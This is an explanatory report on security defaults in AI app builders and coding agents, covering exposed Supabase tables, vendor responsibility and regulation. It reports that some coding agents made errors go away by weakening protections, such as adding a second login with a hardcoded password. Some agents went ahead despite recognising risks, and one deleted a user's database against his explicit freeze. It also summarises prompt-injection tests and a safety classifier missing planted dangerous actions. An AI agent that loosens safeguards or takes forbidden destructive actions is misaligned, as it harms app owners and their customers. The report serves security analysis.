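The best-known case of missing rules is a flaw in Lovable up to 15 April 2025, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. According to its entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), attackers could read or write to tables in the databases of Lovable-generated sites without logging in. A researcher checked 1,645 Lovable apps and found that 170 exposed data, according to posts that Intruder collects beside the entry.

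Lovable disputed the entry. Its stated ground was that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app.

This argument has some merit, because a company that rents out web space doesn't normally answer for what its customers put on their sites, and only the shop owner knows that her price list is meant for everyone and her phone list isn't. But those customers usually write their sites themselves or hire somebody who does. Here Lovable's own agent made the table and left out the rule, and the owner accepted responsibility for a setting she had never heard of.

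The argument is even weaker for a later incident in April 2026, when outsiders could see the chats and code of public Lovable projects. Chats can be more sensitive than the app because people use them to describe their business and sometimes paste in credentials, as the shop owner did with her email key. Lovable keeps those chats on its own systems, so no rule in the customer's database could have protected them.

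### 24,664 sites and 7,403 with email addresses

In November 2026 the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt published a much larger count. According to the summary in KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026), the firm searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 159,041 Lovable projects from December 2025 to September 2026. It then examined the 34,545 that used Supabase and found that 24,664 of them, or 71 percent, sent database records on the first page load to visitors who hadn't logged in. In 7,403 cases, the records contained email addresses.

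The larger number is a poor measure of leaks. A shop's site should show its prices and opening hours to every visitor, and a blog should show its posts. If those are stored in a database, they count as records that anyone can read without a login. Whether an open record is a leak depends on who was supposed to see it, and the database doesn't include that information.

Email addresses are a better sign, though Crissy Field itself says 7,403 isn't a confirmed count of leaks. Some of the addresses were public contacts and some were test data. The sample doesn't represent all Lovable apps, and the firm sells security checks.

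However, the count misses apps that expose only names and phone numbers, as the bicycle shop's would. The researchers sent further read-only queries but never downloaded whole databases, so the affected collections may be larger than they reported.

Some of the data they found can't have been meant for the public. One forum exposed more than 80,000 profiles and 200,000 chat messages. One collection had over 1,000 records with passport numbers, and another had 280,000 emails from a company to its customers. According to Handelsblatt, thieves could have been taking such data for at least a year.

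When the newspaper put the findings to Lovable, the company called the problem industry-wide. Its documentation still makes users responsible for ensuring that an app is secure enough for its purpose. But Lovable now does some of the checking. When a user publishes an app, a "quick scan" automatically looks for problems such as missing access rules. A more thorough "deep scan" runs only if the user starts it. Lovable warns that neither scan guarantees security. It has also raised the possibility of suspending unsafe apps.

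### Is it an industry-wide problem?

The evidence supports Lovable on this point. UpGuard, another security company, checked about 300,000 websites that use Supabase, regardless of who built them. According to *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page by Abbi Labs, which sells such scans, UpGuard reported in September 2026 that anyone could read tables in 16,326 databases. Of these databases, 9,104 held personal data.

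That is about 5 percent of the sites, far below Crissy Field's 71 percent, but the two studies measured different things. Crissy Field counted any record that arrived with the page, including price lists. UpGuard used each site's public key to request a table called `users`, so it would probably have missed a shop whose table is called `customers`. KIberblick reports that in a smaller check in May 2026, Christopher Helm looked at 670 German websites and found almost half of the Supabase databases open. None of these figures is a rate for apps made by people who cannot program, but they make it hard to believe that missing rules are rare.

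Other apps leak because anyone can open them. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the Israeli firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible pages and apps made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 contained sensitive company data. Employees had built many such tools for internal use, but some of the services made apps public unless the maker changed a setting. Where privacy is a paid feature, changing that setting also costs money. Search engines had listed many of the apps, so strangers could find them without knowing the address.

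According to index.vn's summary of Wired's coverage, three of the four companies objected that Red Access had given them too little data or time to respond, but they did not deny that the apps were public. The fourth, Netlify, didn't reply.

In November the security firm Claroc found the same thing on a newer service, Grok's Build mode. It counted 35,578 apps that people could open without signing in, according to Popular AI's *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (2026). Many were harmless, but one held a clinical briefing on a patient in intensive care.

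Row-level security does little for apps like these. If the maker of a staff roster never added a login, the database cannot distinguish a nurse from a stranger, so any rule that shows the roster to one also shows it to the other. The maker first had to decide who the app was for, and the tool could have asked.

### Why agents leave the lock off

Deng and colleagues, who found flaws in 91 percent of 200 live apps, also studied where the flaws came from. They audited each app four times, using two AI systems with two sets of security instructions each. The audits produced 11,150 reports, which the researchers narrowed to 2,125 candidates by merging duplicates and checking that the AI coding tool had introduced each flaw. Another agent tried to work out how an attacker would exploit each candidate and sent harmless test requests to the live app, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers independently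 reviewed these and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

To check for missed flaws, two outside experts audited 20 of the apps without seeing the results, and they found nothing new. The system also found 95.7 percent of the known flaws in a practice website.

More than half of the flaws (55.5 percent) violated a security requirement that the user hadn't stated and the agent hadn't supplied, such as "customers may see only their own details." People rarely state this requirement to a human programmer either, because a good one assumes it.

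Another 8.4 percent appeared when an agent fixed a visible problem by weakening a protection. One agent got past a Supabase login error by adding a second way to log in, with the password written into the code. In other apps, the agent added a check to new parts of the program but not to the old ones. In one video app, it added a check to the new addresses and left eleven older ones open.

To find out what helps, the researchers took 70 of the flaws and rebuilt each project as it had been just before the flaw appeared. They asked an agent for the same feature again and looked at whether the flaw came back. The baseline was a short, non-expert request to GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three OpenAI models. Each variation changed one thing, and they ran every case three times, which gives 210 runs per row:

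| Change from the baseline | Flaw came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| The request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| The agent has a set of security instructions installed | 11.9% |
| The request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| The request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

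Adding a few words about production to the request cut the flaws by more than half, with no downside. The shop owner wouldn't know to add them, but an app builder could add them to every request automatically. It could also install the security instructions. The experiment didn't test the two together, so nobody knows whether the gains add together.

The detailed prompt in the last row, of the expert-looking kind people copy from the internet, did much worse than a plain request from somebody who doesn't know the jargon. From the agents' records, the researchers concluded that detailed instructions made the agent follow the request literally and use less of its own judgement about security.

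These percentages come from flaws that had already happened once, so they aren't the odds that a new app will have a security hole. The results also depended partly on luck, since in 22 percent of the combinations of flaw and set-up, three identical attempts produced a mixture of safe and unsafe code. A builder that has improved its prompts therefore still has to inspect each app.

In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned, the agent identified the risk and went ahead anyway. It often left a warning, a comment in the code or a recommendation for the user, but a code comment is no use to someone who cannot read code.

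### Supabase closes new tables

Until 2026, a new table in a Supabase project was normally open to the Data API as soon as it was created. Besides row-level security, the database had a second layer of protection called grants, which decide whether a class of visitor may use a table at all. But Supabase automatically granted anonymous visitors permission to read, add, change and delete data, so if row-level security was off, a stranger could also have erased the customer list.

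On 28 April 2026, Supabase (2026) announced in its changelog that it would stop doing this. The company explains that when it started, a person reviewed each database change and turned on row-level security along the way. Now agents and scripts create tables, often without anyone reviewing them. Knight (2026) reports in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* that AI agents create 60 percent of Supabase's new databases.

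The new setting was optional at first. Supabase began making it the default for new projects on 30 May and set 30 October as the date for existing ones. Abbi Labs says it has been in force since that day. From then on, a new table stays closed to the Data API until somebody writes an explicit grant. Existing tables keep their old permissions.

Suppose the owner built her app in March 2026, before the default changed, and the agent did not turn on row-level security for the `customers` table. In November she asks for a loyalty scheme, and the agent creates a `points` table, again without row-level security. Strangers can still read `customers` but not `points`, because the agent created `points` after the change.

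Her loyalty page can't read `points` either, so the agent gets an error when it tests the page. Supabase included in that error the exact command that would grant the missing permission, so that an agent can correct itself. Firerun's *Supabase Cuts Default Data API Access on All Projects Oct. 30* (2026) argues that a visible error is better than exposing data without anyone noticing.

But if an agent runs the command suggested in the message and does nothing else, the page works and `points` is as exposed as `customers`. Supabase tells developers to write the grant, turn on row-level security, and add the rules together, but the change to grants doesn't enforce the other two steps. The new default is a real gain because a table stays closed when the grant is forgotten, though it can't do much when an agent writes the grant and skips the other steps.

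Supabase had an obvious reason to leave existing tables unchanged. Withdrawing all the old permissions overnight would have stopped many working apps, perhaps including the bicycle shop's booking form, until their owners wrote grants to restore them. So the company sent emails and flagged the tables in its Security Advisor, a page that lists risky settings. Owners who understand what a grant is can close their old tables with one command. The others still have the default they started with, a point KIberblick makes about the apps in the Crissy Field study.

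### Warn, block, or make it impossible

A warning is the cheapest remedy for a vendor and breaks nothing. It suits professionals well, because they can check the rules themselves and need only be told where to look. Supabase's changelog (Supabase, 2026) lists a tester that runs a query as any kind of visitor and reports which rules applied. In *One query to audit the PostgreSQL row-level security an AI app builder* (2026), Oleg Naryzhnykh, who takes over apps built with Lovable and similar tools, provides a ready-made command for checking the rules those tools write.

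The shop owner wouldn't understand a warning that reads "RLS disabled on public.customers". She might sensibly ask the agent to fix it, but she couldn't tell afterwards whether the new rule lets users read only their own row or lets anyone logged in read every row. A warning also leaves the app open until she acts on it.

A check that blocks publication comes at the best time, before any real customer has entered a phone number. Deng and colleagues recommend something similar, that the tool should stop work when an agent has recognised a risk but not resolved it, instead of just leaving a note. The tool could also test the finished app from outside, as an attacker would, by requesting every table with the public key and no login. It could then create two test accounts and check whether one can read the other's rows, which would catch a rule that lets every logged-in visitor read everything.

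The builder can't work out by testing whether an open table is supposed to be open. If it blocks every open table, nobody can publish a price list. If it lets the owner click past the block, it is relying on a prompt again. It should probably ask her about the content instead: "Anyone on the internet will be able to read your customers' names and phone numbers. Is that what you want?" Only the owner can answer that, and she needs no technical knowledge to do so. The builder can then turn her answer into a rule.

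A check at publication also has to run again whenever the app changes. For an app that is already live, the equivalent of blocking publication is suspending it. Suspension is harsh, because the shop would lose bookings while its page was down, but customers can telephone for a day or two, and a leak can't be undone. A vendor that suspends an app should also offer a repair, since the owner can't write one.

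The third remedy is to build the platform so that the unsafe state can't arise. Supabase's change goes some way towards this. A builder could go further and refuse to open any table that has no rules, or generate the rules itself from a few fixed choices, such as "only me", "each customer sees their own" and "everyone". An agent could still make the wrong choice, but it couldn't skip the choice. Fixed choices would make the builder less flexible, because an app in which a mechanic sees only the repairs assigned to him would need a fourth choice, and users would soon want more.

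Putting a server program back between the browser and the database would remove the public key, but the agent would then have to write the checks into the server's code, and agents leave those out too. Of the 339 access-control flaws that Deng and colleagues found, 261 were in this kind of server code.

When a platform controls access, one mistake can also expose every app built on it. Adalo, a service for building apps without code, controls database access for all its customers. CERT/CC, a US centre that publishes warnings about software flaws, reported in 2026 that Adalo's servers returned complete user records even when the app's maker had chosen to display only a few fields. Logged-in users of one app could also query the tables of others. The flaw affected more than a million apps, and their makers could not prevent or fix it.

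After a case like that, an expert may reasonably prefer a lock she can inspect and replace. The shop owner can't inspect or replace any lock, so she gives up very little by leaving it to the platform. Adalo could in principle repair a million apps with one change to its own servers. With Lovable and Supabase, the rules sit in thousands of separate databases, and someone has to repair them one at a time.

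Supabase could partly solve this problem for apps already online by extending a step it took earlier in 2026. It switched off GraphQL, a second way of querying the database, for existing projects that were more than 30 days old and had never had any GraphQL traffic. It could also withdraw anonymous access to old tables where no visitor has used it for months, with little risk of breaking an app. This wouldn't help the bicycle shop, whose customer table is in use every day. That table needs a proper access rule, which would most likely come from the builder's agent. The agent could write the rule, test it on a copy of the app with two invented customers, and ask the owner whether each of them should be able to see the other's phone number.

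## Which protections are on from the start, and which must be found or paid for?

Suppose the bicycle shop's owner had built her booking app on Base44 instead of Replit, with the same prompts. Base44 offers a separate test database, and gives a bookings app as an example of why someone might want one. But the feature requires the Builder plan or higher, and the user has to find the switch for it under "Advanced Capabilities" in the settings. Without it, the preview uses live data, so any bookings the owner invents to test the form are saved among the real ones.

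The table compares Base44's defaults with those of the other tools she might have picked. Bolt, from StackBlitz, and v0, from the web hosting company Vercel, are app builders. Google offers AI Studio, which builds apps in the browser, and Antigravity, a code editor designed for agents.

"Always on" means the user cannot turn the protection off. "On" means it starts on but the user can turn it off, "off" means the user has to turn it on, and "paid" means it requires a higher plan. Dates refer to the vendors' documentation or announcements and are in 2026 unless another year is given. Entries without a date rely on undated pages. "Not documented" means the vendor's help pages don't cover the protection. A question mark means the default is unconfirmed, though the product may well have the protection.

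| Tool | Separate live data | Agent's reach at first use | Automatic snapshots | What needs approval | Who can open a new app | Check before publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Always on (Dec) | Always on: cannot change live data (Dec) | On: 7 days of live data; longer is paid | Always on: database changes at publishing (Dec) | ? | Scan available (May 2025); default ? |
| Lovable | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | On: quick scan (Nov) |
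| Base44 | Off, and paid (Nov) | Live data, unless test data is on (Nov) | Paid: 7 or 30 days (Oct) | ? | Depends on the app; private is paid (Dec) | Off; code analysis is paid (Nov) |
| Bolt | Not documented (Nov) | ? | Code: on, length not documented. Data: not documented (Nov) | ? | Everyone; private is paid (Dec) | Off; full audit is paid (Dec) |
| v0 | Off: left to the user (Aug) | Project sandbox, plus connected services (Aug) | ? | On: v0 decides about unlisted commands (Aug) | User chooses at first publishing | Flagged flaws need review (2025) |
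| Claude Code, Cowork | Left to the user | Claude Code: the user's own access; sandbox off | Claude Code: on, about 30 days, file edits only | On: classifier (Aug, Oct); Cowork asks before permanent deletion | ? | ? |
| Codex | Left to the user | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Cursor | Left to the user | ? | On: agent's changes only; length ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Google AI Studio, Antigravity | ? | ? | AI Studio: restore points; length ? | ? | ? | ? |

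### Vendors that own the database

Replit can keep its agent from changing live bookings because it creates both the test and live databases and decides which address and password the agent gets. Base44 and Bolt also supply the customer's database, so they could do the same for every customer. Bolt sets up a database whenever an app needs one, on every plan, but its help index lists no page on separating test data from live data.

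v0 has less control. Its agent runs commands in a sandbox on Vercel's side, away from the owner's laptop, but the app's data may be with an outside company such as Neon or Supabase. Once the user connects that database, the agent can query and manage it. Vercel ties each connection to one project and one database, which prevents some mix-ups, though that one database may be the live one. In Vercel's *Security*, separate keys for development and production appear in a list of best practices for the user to follow.

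The vendor of a local agent owns neither the computer nor the database, so it can separate them only by adding a sandbox. It does decide whether a user's own bans still apply after she turns off permission prompts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code enforces a rule that forbids a command even in the mode that skips permission checks. In v0, however, Full Permissions mode ignores such rules. This difference matters mostly to programmers, since few other people will ever write such a rule.

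Hosting also lets a vendor repair apps that are already live. *Security vulnerabilities across the internet* (Kennedy, 2026) describes how Replit responded to a series of flaws in widely used software that October. One certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites' identities, had used keys that attackers could guess. Replit automatically removed that authority from the trusted list in 95 percent of published apps. For flaws in Node.js and PHP, which run many apps' server code, Replit blocked attacks at its firewall and prepared patched versions.

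The patched versions take effect only when the owner publishes again. Until then, a Node.js app can still be attacked through a reply from another service, because the firewall filters only incoming requests. An email about Node.js would puzzle the shop owner, but she can press a button to republish. No app builder could have done any of this for her if her app ran on the computer in the shop.

### Pressing "publish"

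Base44's *Managing access* describes a feature that sets who can open a new app based on the type of app. Landing pages and portfolios become public with no login, and some other apps become public to anyone who signs in, even if the owner never picked that setting. This is better than one rule for every app, but "anyone who signs in" may include any stranger who creates an account, and the owner of a staff roster might easily assume that the login page keeps strangers out.

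Bolt sites are public by default. Bolt lists private sites as a paid option, and a site with its own web address can only be public. When v0 users first publish an app, Vercel has them choose who can open it, although the choices depend on their plan. This is the safest of the three designs for a beginner, because she has to make the choice and can do so without understanding code. According to Vercel, v0 chats are also private unless the user shares them. That default would have prevented an exposure like the one at Lovable in April 2026.

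The vendors also differ in whether security checks start automatically. Lovable's quick scan does. Base44 and Bolt recommend a check before publishing, but users must start it themselves. Base44 tells customers on the same page that they don't need to be security experts and that they are responsible for their app's security settings.

Vercel goes further and can block a release. According to its *When code is written by AI, secure defaults must be the foundation*, the platform flags vulnerabilities and requires a review before the app goes live, and it blocked more than 17,000 insecure deployments in July 2025 alone. Common problems included exposed keys and server addresses that could be accessed without a login. A vendor can therefore block thousands of releases a month and stay in business, though the figure doesn't include insecure deployments that Vercel missed.

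### Defaults that followed an accident

Replit made separate databases the default in December 2025, after the deletion of Jason Lemkin's data that July. Railway's 48-hour delay followed the PocketOS deletion of April 2026. Each vendor linked its change to the incident before it. Replit had introduced a security scan two months before Lemkin's loss (Replit, 2025), but it checks an app's code, not the agent's commands.

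Other changes are harder to trace to an incident. Bolt has made new database tables private by default since 30 October 2026, about eighteen months after the flaw in Lovable's apps showed the danger of leaving tables open to strangers. Supabase applied the same change to existing projects on the same day, and Bolt lets customers move their database into their own Supabase account. Bolt's databases therefore probably run on Supabase and got the new default from there.

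The new rule covers only tables created after that date. Vendors commonly limit new protections this way, so their earliest customers often have the weakest defaults. Bolt, for example, checks app users' passwords against lists of leaked ones, but turned this on only for new databases. The owner of an older database has to find the switch.

Some protections reached more customers without a public accident happening first. In an earlier version of Base44's *Data version history*, saved copies of an app's data were available only to Enterprise customers, who had to turn the feature on. A customer asked for automatic backups in *Automated periodic full backup & one-click restore for Base44 apps*, pointing out that the editor's version history covered code but not data. Base44 now backs up data automatically for customers on its Elite and Enterprise plans.

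Defaults can also vary by country. Since 7 October 2026, Bolt may train AI models on what customers put into their projects and chats unless they opt out. For accounts in the EU, the UK and Switzerland, this training is off by default. Bolt doesn't explain the difference, but data protection law is the obvious reason.

### What a higher plan buys

On Base44, the shop owner would have to move up several plans to get all these protections. She needs Starter or higher to make an app private. Builder adds the test database and the part of the security scan that analyses the app's own code. Backups of her data start at Elite, which keeps them for 7 days, while Business and Enterprise keep them for 30.

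Base44 lets the user restore a single table from a backup and saves the current data first, so she can undo the restore. Records added after the restore point go to the trash for 30 days. After the renamed-column accident, she could have recovered the 54 newer bookings from there.

The restore would not have brought back her customers' numbers, though, because Base44 doesn't restore a field that no longer exists in the table. She would have had to download the old table as a spreadsheet and copy the numbers from there. She would also have needed a plan that includes backups before the accident, because backups begin only when the feature becomes active, and upgrading afterward would not have recovered any earlier history.

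Bolt automatically saves versions of an app's code but warns that going back to an earlier version leaves the database unchanged. Its help pages describe how to export database rows by hand but don't mention backing them up automatically. Only paying customers get the full security audit, which reviews the whole project and fixes most of what it finds. Everyone else gets a lighter check of the database settings. That check can flag a rule that lets anyone read a table, which is probably the most useful finding for the shop.

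### Should safety cost extra?

Vendors have a reasonable case for charging for some of these protections, since paying customers would be funding millions of experiments if free accounts got them all without limit. Replit meters the storage behind its live databases, and the stored history grows with how far back it goes and how much the data changes. The daily backups that Replit (2026) added in September take more space for each day the customer keeps. Security checks also cost money to run. Base44 says its checks use up the customer's credits, while Bolt allows paying customers 30 audits a day without using their tokens.

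For an app like the shop's, however, the amounts of data are tiny. If each of 400 bookings takes 200 bytes, the whole table is 80 kilobytes, and thirty complete daily copies come to 2.4 megabytes, about the size of one phone photo. An abandoned experiment adds very little to its change history, because nothing in it changes. A vendor could give every app a month of history up to some size limit and charge only for apps that exceed it.

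Keeping an app private costs the vendor even less, since it mainly has to check who is requesting the page before showing it. But public apps have commercial value to the vendor. Free public apps on Base44 carry an "Edit with Base44" badge, and anyone who clicks it can copy the app into their own account. Hiding the badge requires a paid plan.

Netlify, another host for AI-built apps, includes private projects in its free plan, according to its *Protect deploys*, but only the account's owner can see them, and sharing them with a team requires the Pro plan. Charging for sharing seems fairer, because the owner can keep strangers out without paying. But someone who wants her staff to see a roster may still make it public to avoid the fee.

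A vendor can also pay for a protection itself. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to check actions, and each check uses extra tokens. When Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default, it stopped charging subscribers for those tokens, so subscribers save no money by turning the check off.

Beginners won't buy a protection they don't know they need. For example, an owner who has never heard of a production database won't pay for a second database. Dor Zvi, whose firm Red Access found thousands of exposed business apps, told Axios that educating the whole world about security isn't feasible, and that his own mother builds apps with Lovable. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded to the findings by saying that customers can change their privacy settings with a single click. They can, but this helps only customers who realise their apps are public.

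Charging for a longer history or a larger team seems fair, but charging for the first private app, the first few days of backups, or a test database is much harder to defend. Without them, the cheapest plan exposes beginners to the accidents they are least able to foresee.

### When the documentation is wrong or out of date

In May 2026, Vercel's *Terminal commands* promised that v0's default mode would pause and show the exact command before running anything outside a list of mostly read-only commands, and that `rm -rf` stayed blocked in every mode. By August, Vercel was telling users that v0 decides whether to ask before running an unlisted command. The block on `rm -rf` had become a text pattern that Full Permissions mode skips and that may miss equivalent spellings such as `rm -fr`.

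Vercel did not say whether it had changed the product or corrected the description. If it corrected the description, people who read the page in May were relying on a protection they didn't have.

A setting's label can also mislead. When a v0 user connects an outside service, such as a database, the connection starts on "Ask for Approval". According to Vercel's *MCP Integrations*, this setting currently only makes the service's tools available to the agent. In the default mode, the agent makes most calls to those tools without asking, except when a risk check judges from a tool's name that it might be destructive. An owner who had connected her live bookings and read "Ask for Approval" would expect the agent to ask before deleting any.

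A snapshot can also be missing when somebody needs it. In *URGENT*, a post on Google's developer forum, an AI Studio user reported that the restore points of several older projects had disappeared. A power failure had interrupted a prompt, and the user needed the app's last working state. Google had changed how AI Studio stores projects after the user created these, and the user wondered whether that was the cause. A single report can't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to test a restore before depending on one.

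Outside tests are better evidence than documentation, though Anthropic arranged the main ones so far, which cover coding agents. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each against Claude Code and Codex. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83 percent succeeded in Auto-review mode, where an automatic reviewer checks actions, and 19.03 percent succeeded in Full Access mode.

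The choice of mode made a large difference in Codex but almost none in Claude Code. Only 0.09 percent of attacks on Claude Code worked even with the permission checks off, so most of its resistance came from the models. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results. The testers also used their own browser connection, which left out any safeguards in the vendors' versions.

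In a second test, the safety company Apollo Research planted dangerous actions in records of real coding work. Auto mode's classifier missed 12 percent of them at first, and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

Neither test covers the protections that matter most to the shop owner, such as whether an app builder keeps invented bookings apart from real ones. A tester could check that in an afternoon by building the same booking app on each vendor's free plan, entering a few "real" customers, and asking the agent to delete the test bookings. The tester would see which customers remained and whether a beginner could restore any that were lost.

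## Why should the vendor carry the burden of safety, and how far?

If an agent deleted real customer records in that test, the vendor could reply that it sells a separate test database to anyone who wants one. Security engineers have argued against replies like this since the 1970s, and governments have more recently agreed with them. Most of their arguments apply to coding agents too, but the engineers and governments were considering products that do nothing until somebody uses them.

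### Three principles from 1975

In 1975, many people often shared one computer, and each needed protection from the others. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published that year, set out eight design principles for such machines. Three of them apply directly to defaults.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless somebody has granted it. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965, argue that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If an engineer forgets to grant a permission, a user gets an error and complains, but in a system that allows everything by default, a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed because everybody can carry on working.

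Supabase's new default for tables works the same way. But in 1975, the person who got such an error would probably have asked somebody with authority to fix it. An agent can often make the error go away by weakening the protection, as agents did in some of the apps that Deng and colleagues audited. So with agents, a fail-safe default also needs a limit on what the agent can grant.

Least privilege suits agents better than most security principles do, because its main purpose is to limit damage from accidents and errors. Saltzer and Schroeder add that narrow permissions leave fewer programs to check after something goes wrong. If the shop's mailing list disappears, an investigator can rule out every program whose email key can only send messages.

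Limiting an agent's access is difficult because its job changes with each message, while most programs in 1975 had a fixed job. An agent with the right access for adding a form has the wrong access ten minutes later, when the owner wants to email everyone about the holiday closure. The tool has to widen and narrow the agent's access as the work changes, which no administrator of a shared computer had to do every few minutes.

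The third principle, psychological acceptability, is that controls should match how users already think about what they are protecting. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that a user who has to translate her intention into a very different language will make errors. Base44's option to open an app to anyone who signs in requires such a translation, because the owner of a staff roster is thinking of her four mechanics, not accounts. A choice labelled "only people I invite" would need no translation.

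### What CISA and its partners asked of vendors

In April 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and several partner agencies asked software companies to make their products safe before selling them. By the time they revised the guidance in October, 18 agencies had joined, including Britain's, Germany's and Japan's. CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* defines a product as secure by default if it resists common attacks "out of the box", without the customer having to take extra steps or pay extra. The agencies compare this to seatbelts, which car makers include in every new car. Base44 and Bolt don't meet this standard when they charge for making an app private.

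The agencies' first principle is that a manufacturer should take ownership of its customers' security outcomes. It should judge itself by whether customers are safer, not only by how much it has spent on security. CISA objects in particular to companies that explain a breach by saying the customer hadn't turned on a feature. The company should instead say whether the feature would have prevented the breach, and consider turning it on by default for free.

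Lovable first responded to its missing access rules by saying that customers accept responsibility for their own data, which is close to the explanation the agencies criticise. Replit came closer to what the agencies ask for when it made separate databases the default after Lemkin's loss.

The guidance also calls for manuals that explain how to loosen a product's safe settings, instead of hardening guides, which list the settings a customer should change to make a product safe. Vercel's advice to v0 users to keep separate keys for development and production is a small example of a hardening guide. CISA finds that customers often can't find such guides or lack the expertise to follow them, and that millions of customers end up doing the same work separately.

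CISA recommends that vendors start with the safe settings and publish a "loosening guide" that explains in plain language what the customer risks by relaxing each one. For Replit's switch that allows editing of the live database, an entry the shop owner could use might read: "You will be changing your real bookings. If you make a mistake, you can go back to any moment in the last seven days, but you will lose bookings made since then."

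The agencies expect the customer's senior executives to make such decisions after weighing security against other business needs. In the bicycle shop, the owner runs the business and also repairs the bicycles. CISA also advises manufacturers to remove unsafe old features even if this breaks something, assuming that customers have staff who can carry out an upgrade. If Supabase followed that advice and closed its old tables, it would also have to supply a repair, because the shop owner couldn't write one.

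### An agent that can change the settings

The agencies say their principles apply to AI software, though some practices may need modification. They don't specify the modifications needed for a product that runs commands and changes databases by itself.

The most obvious gap in the guidance is that it only addresses attackers. In a footnote, CISA limits "safety" to protecting customers from malicious cyber activity. Saltzer and Schroeder likewise left out mechanisms that only limit the consequences of honest mistakes, because a determined intruder could get around them. But Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database using a valid credential, with no intruder involved. So a product could fully meet the 2023 definition and still let its own agent delete everything in the shop's calendar.

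Another gap is that a local agent normally runs as the logged-in user, so the operating system cannot distinguish the agent deleting the tax folder from the owner deleting it. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "principal" for whoever receives permissions and is accountable for using them. If the agent is a separate principal, the vendor can give it fewer permissions than the owner has. Replit's published apps come fairly close to this, since the owner can edit live rows and the agent can only read a copy.

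With two identities, a platform can also apply separation of privilege, an idea from the 1975 list. A bank's safe-deposit box needs two keys, so one careless or dishonest person can't open it alone. Similarly, a platform could let the agent request a permanent deletion but require the owner to confirm it on a page the agent can't operate.

In the guidance, CISA also assumes that a safe default stays in place until the customer changes it, and wants the product to make her acutely aware of the risk when she does. But an agent can relax the setting without the owner choosing anything, for example by granting strangers access to a Supabase table so that a page will load. The guidance has no rule against this, so vendors need to add one: an agent must not be able to loosen its own limits, or the app's, without the owner's decision.

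Koul and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at Thoughtworks, where engineers told them that instructing an agent to be safe doesn't ensure that it will be. They now load written security rules into each session, but also recommend automatic checks that stop unsafe code from going live even when the agent ignores the rules. They also recommend giving non-programmers templates with login, private storage and credential handling already set up. After the engineers had reworked the marketing department's video tool, 150 people used it during a company hackathon. The shop owner has no engineering team to add protections that the vendor leaves out.

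Finally, the doctrine depends on a clear distinction between manufacturer and customer. The shop owner is a customer of the app builder, but she is also, in a sense, the manufacturer of an app that other people use. Taken literally, the guidance would make her responsible to her own customers for the app's security.

Deng and colleagues call this problem "responsibility misalignment". The agent does most of the design and programming, but many tools leave the user responsible for reviewing, publishing and maintaining the result. They traced 72 of the 1,186 flaws in their study to a security step that the agent left to the user. In one project, the agent exported the database to backup files and implicitly left it to the user to keep those files out of the public copy of the code. The user published the files, which contained names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. A vendor whose agent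 creates such files can exclude them much more easily than a user who doesn't know they exist.

### From a pledge to a law

CISA's guidance is voluntary, and the agency also ran a pledge. According to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025), some 300 companies had signed it by April 2025, when Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who helped lead the programme, announced their resignations. Jack Cable, who had led it with them, had left in January.

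Bridget Bean, then CISA's acting director, told Cybersecurity Dive that the approach would "evolve" but that the agency remained committed to the principles. In October 2026, while still recovering from large staff cuts, the agency published a four-year plan (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*).

Much of the work has since moved outside government. Lord and Zabierek first continued it at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, as MeriTalk reported in *Former CISA Officials to Continue Secure by Design Efforts at IST*. In November 2026 they founded a nonprofit, the Software Safety Institute. Two industry bodies, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) and SAFECode, publish a guide for assessing whether software is secure by design. In July, CIS (2026) announced a new version with more on AI. These groups can persuade vendors to change a default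 but cannot order them to.

The British government published its own Software Security Code of Practice in May 2025. It is also voluntary, and addresses companies that sell software to organisations. Its 14 principles include following secure-by-design and secure-by-default practice throughout development, and giving customers at least a year's notice before ending support for a product. If Replit gave the same notice before ending support for a feature, the owner of an app with a shared database would have at least a year to find somebody who can move the data.

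The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, requires manufacturers to supply products in a secure default configuration and let users reset them to that state. It covers "products with digital elements", roughly any hardware or software that can connect to a device or network. For tailor-made products, the manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise.

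Another requirement in the Act may matter more for agents. A product must protect stored data against "any manipulation or modification not authorised by the user". The wording doesn't mention an attacker. Lemkin had forbidden all changes when the agent deleted his database, so the deletion seems to fit. A vendor would probably reply that Lemkin had already authorised the agent to work on the database. This part of the Act doesn't apply yet, so regulators haven't had to settle the point.

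The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents took effect on 11 September 2026. In *CRA Reporting Begins 11 September 2026* (2026), SAFECode had told manufacturers to prepare for that date. The rules on product design, including the secure default, apply from 11 December 2027. A product already on the market by then has to meet the design rules only if the manufacturer later substantially modifies it.

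The Act covers products, and many app builders are services that people open in a browser. Its likely reach is therefore uneven:

| What somebody supplies | Does the Act apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A local agent the user installs | Yes, if supplied commercially, even for free | It is software that connects to a network |
| An app builder used only in a browser | Probably not | It is a hosted service |
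| A phone or desktop program for an app builder | Yes, probably with the servers it needs | The Act includes remote processing that a product depends on |
| The shop's booking page | Probably not | It is a website |
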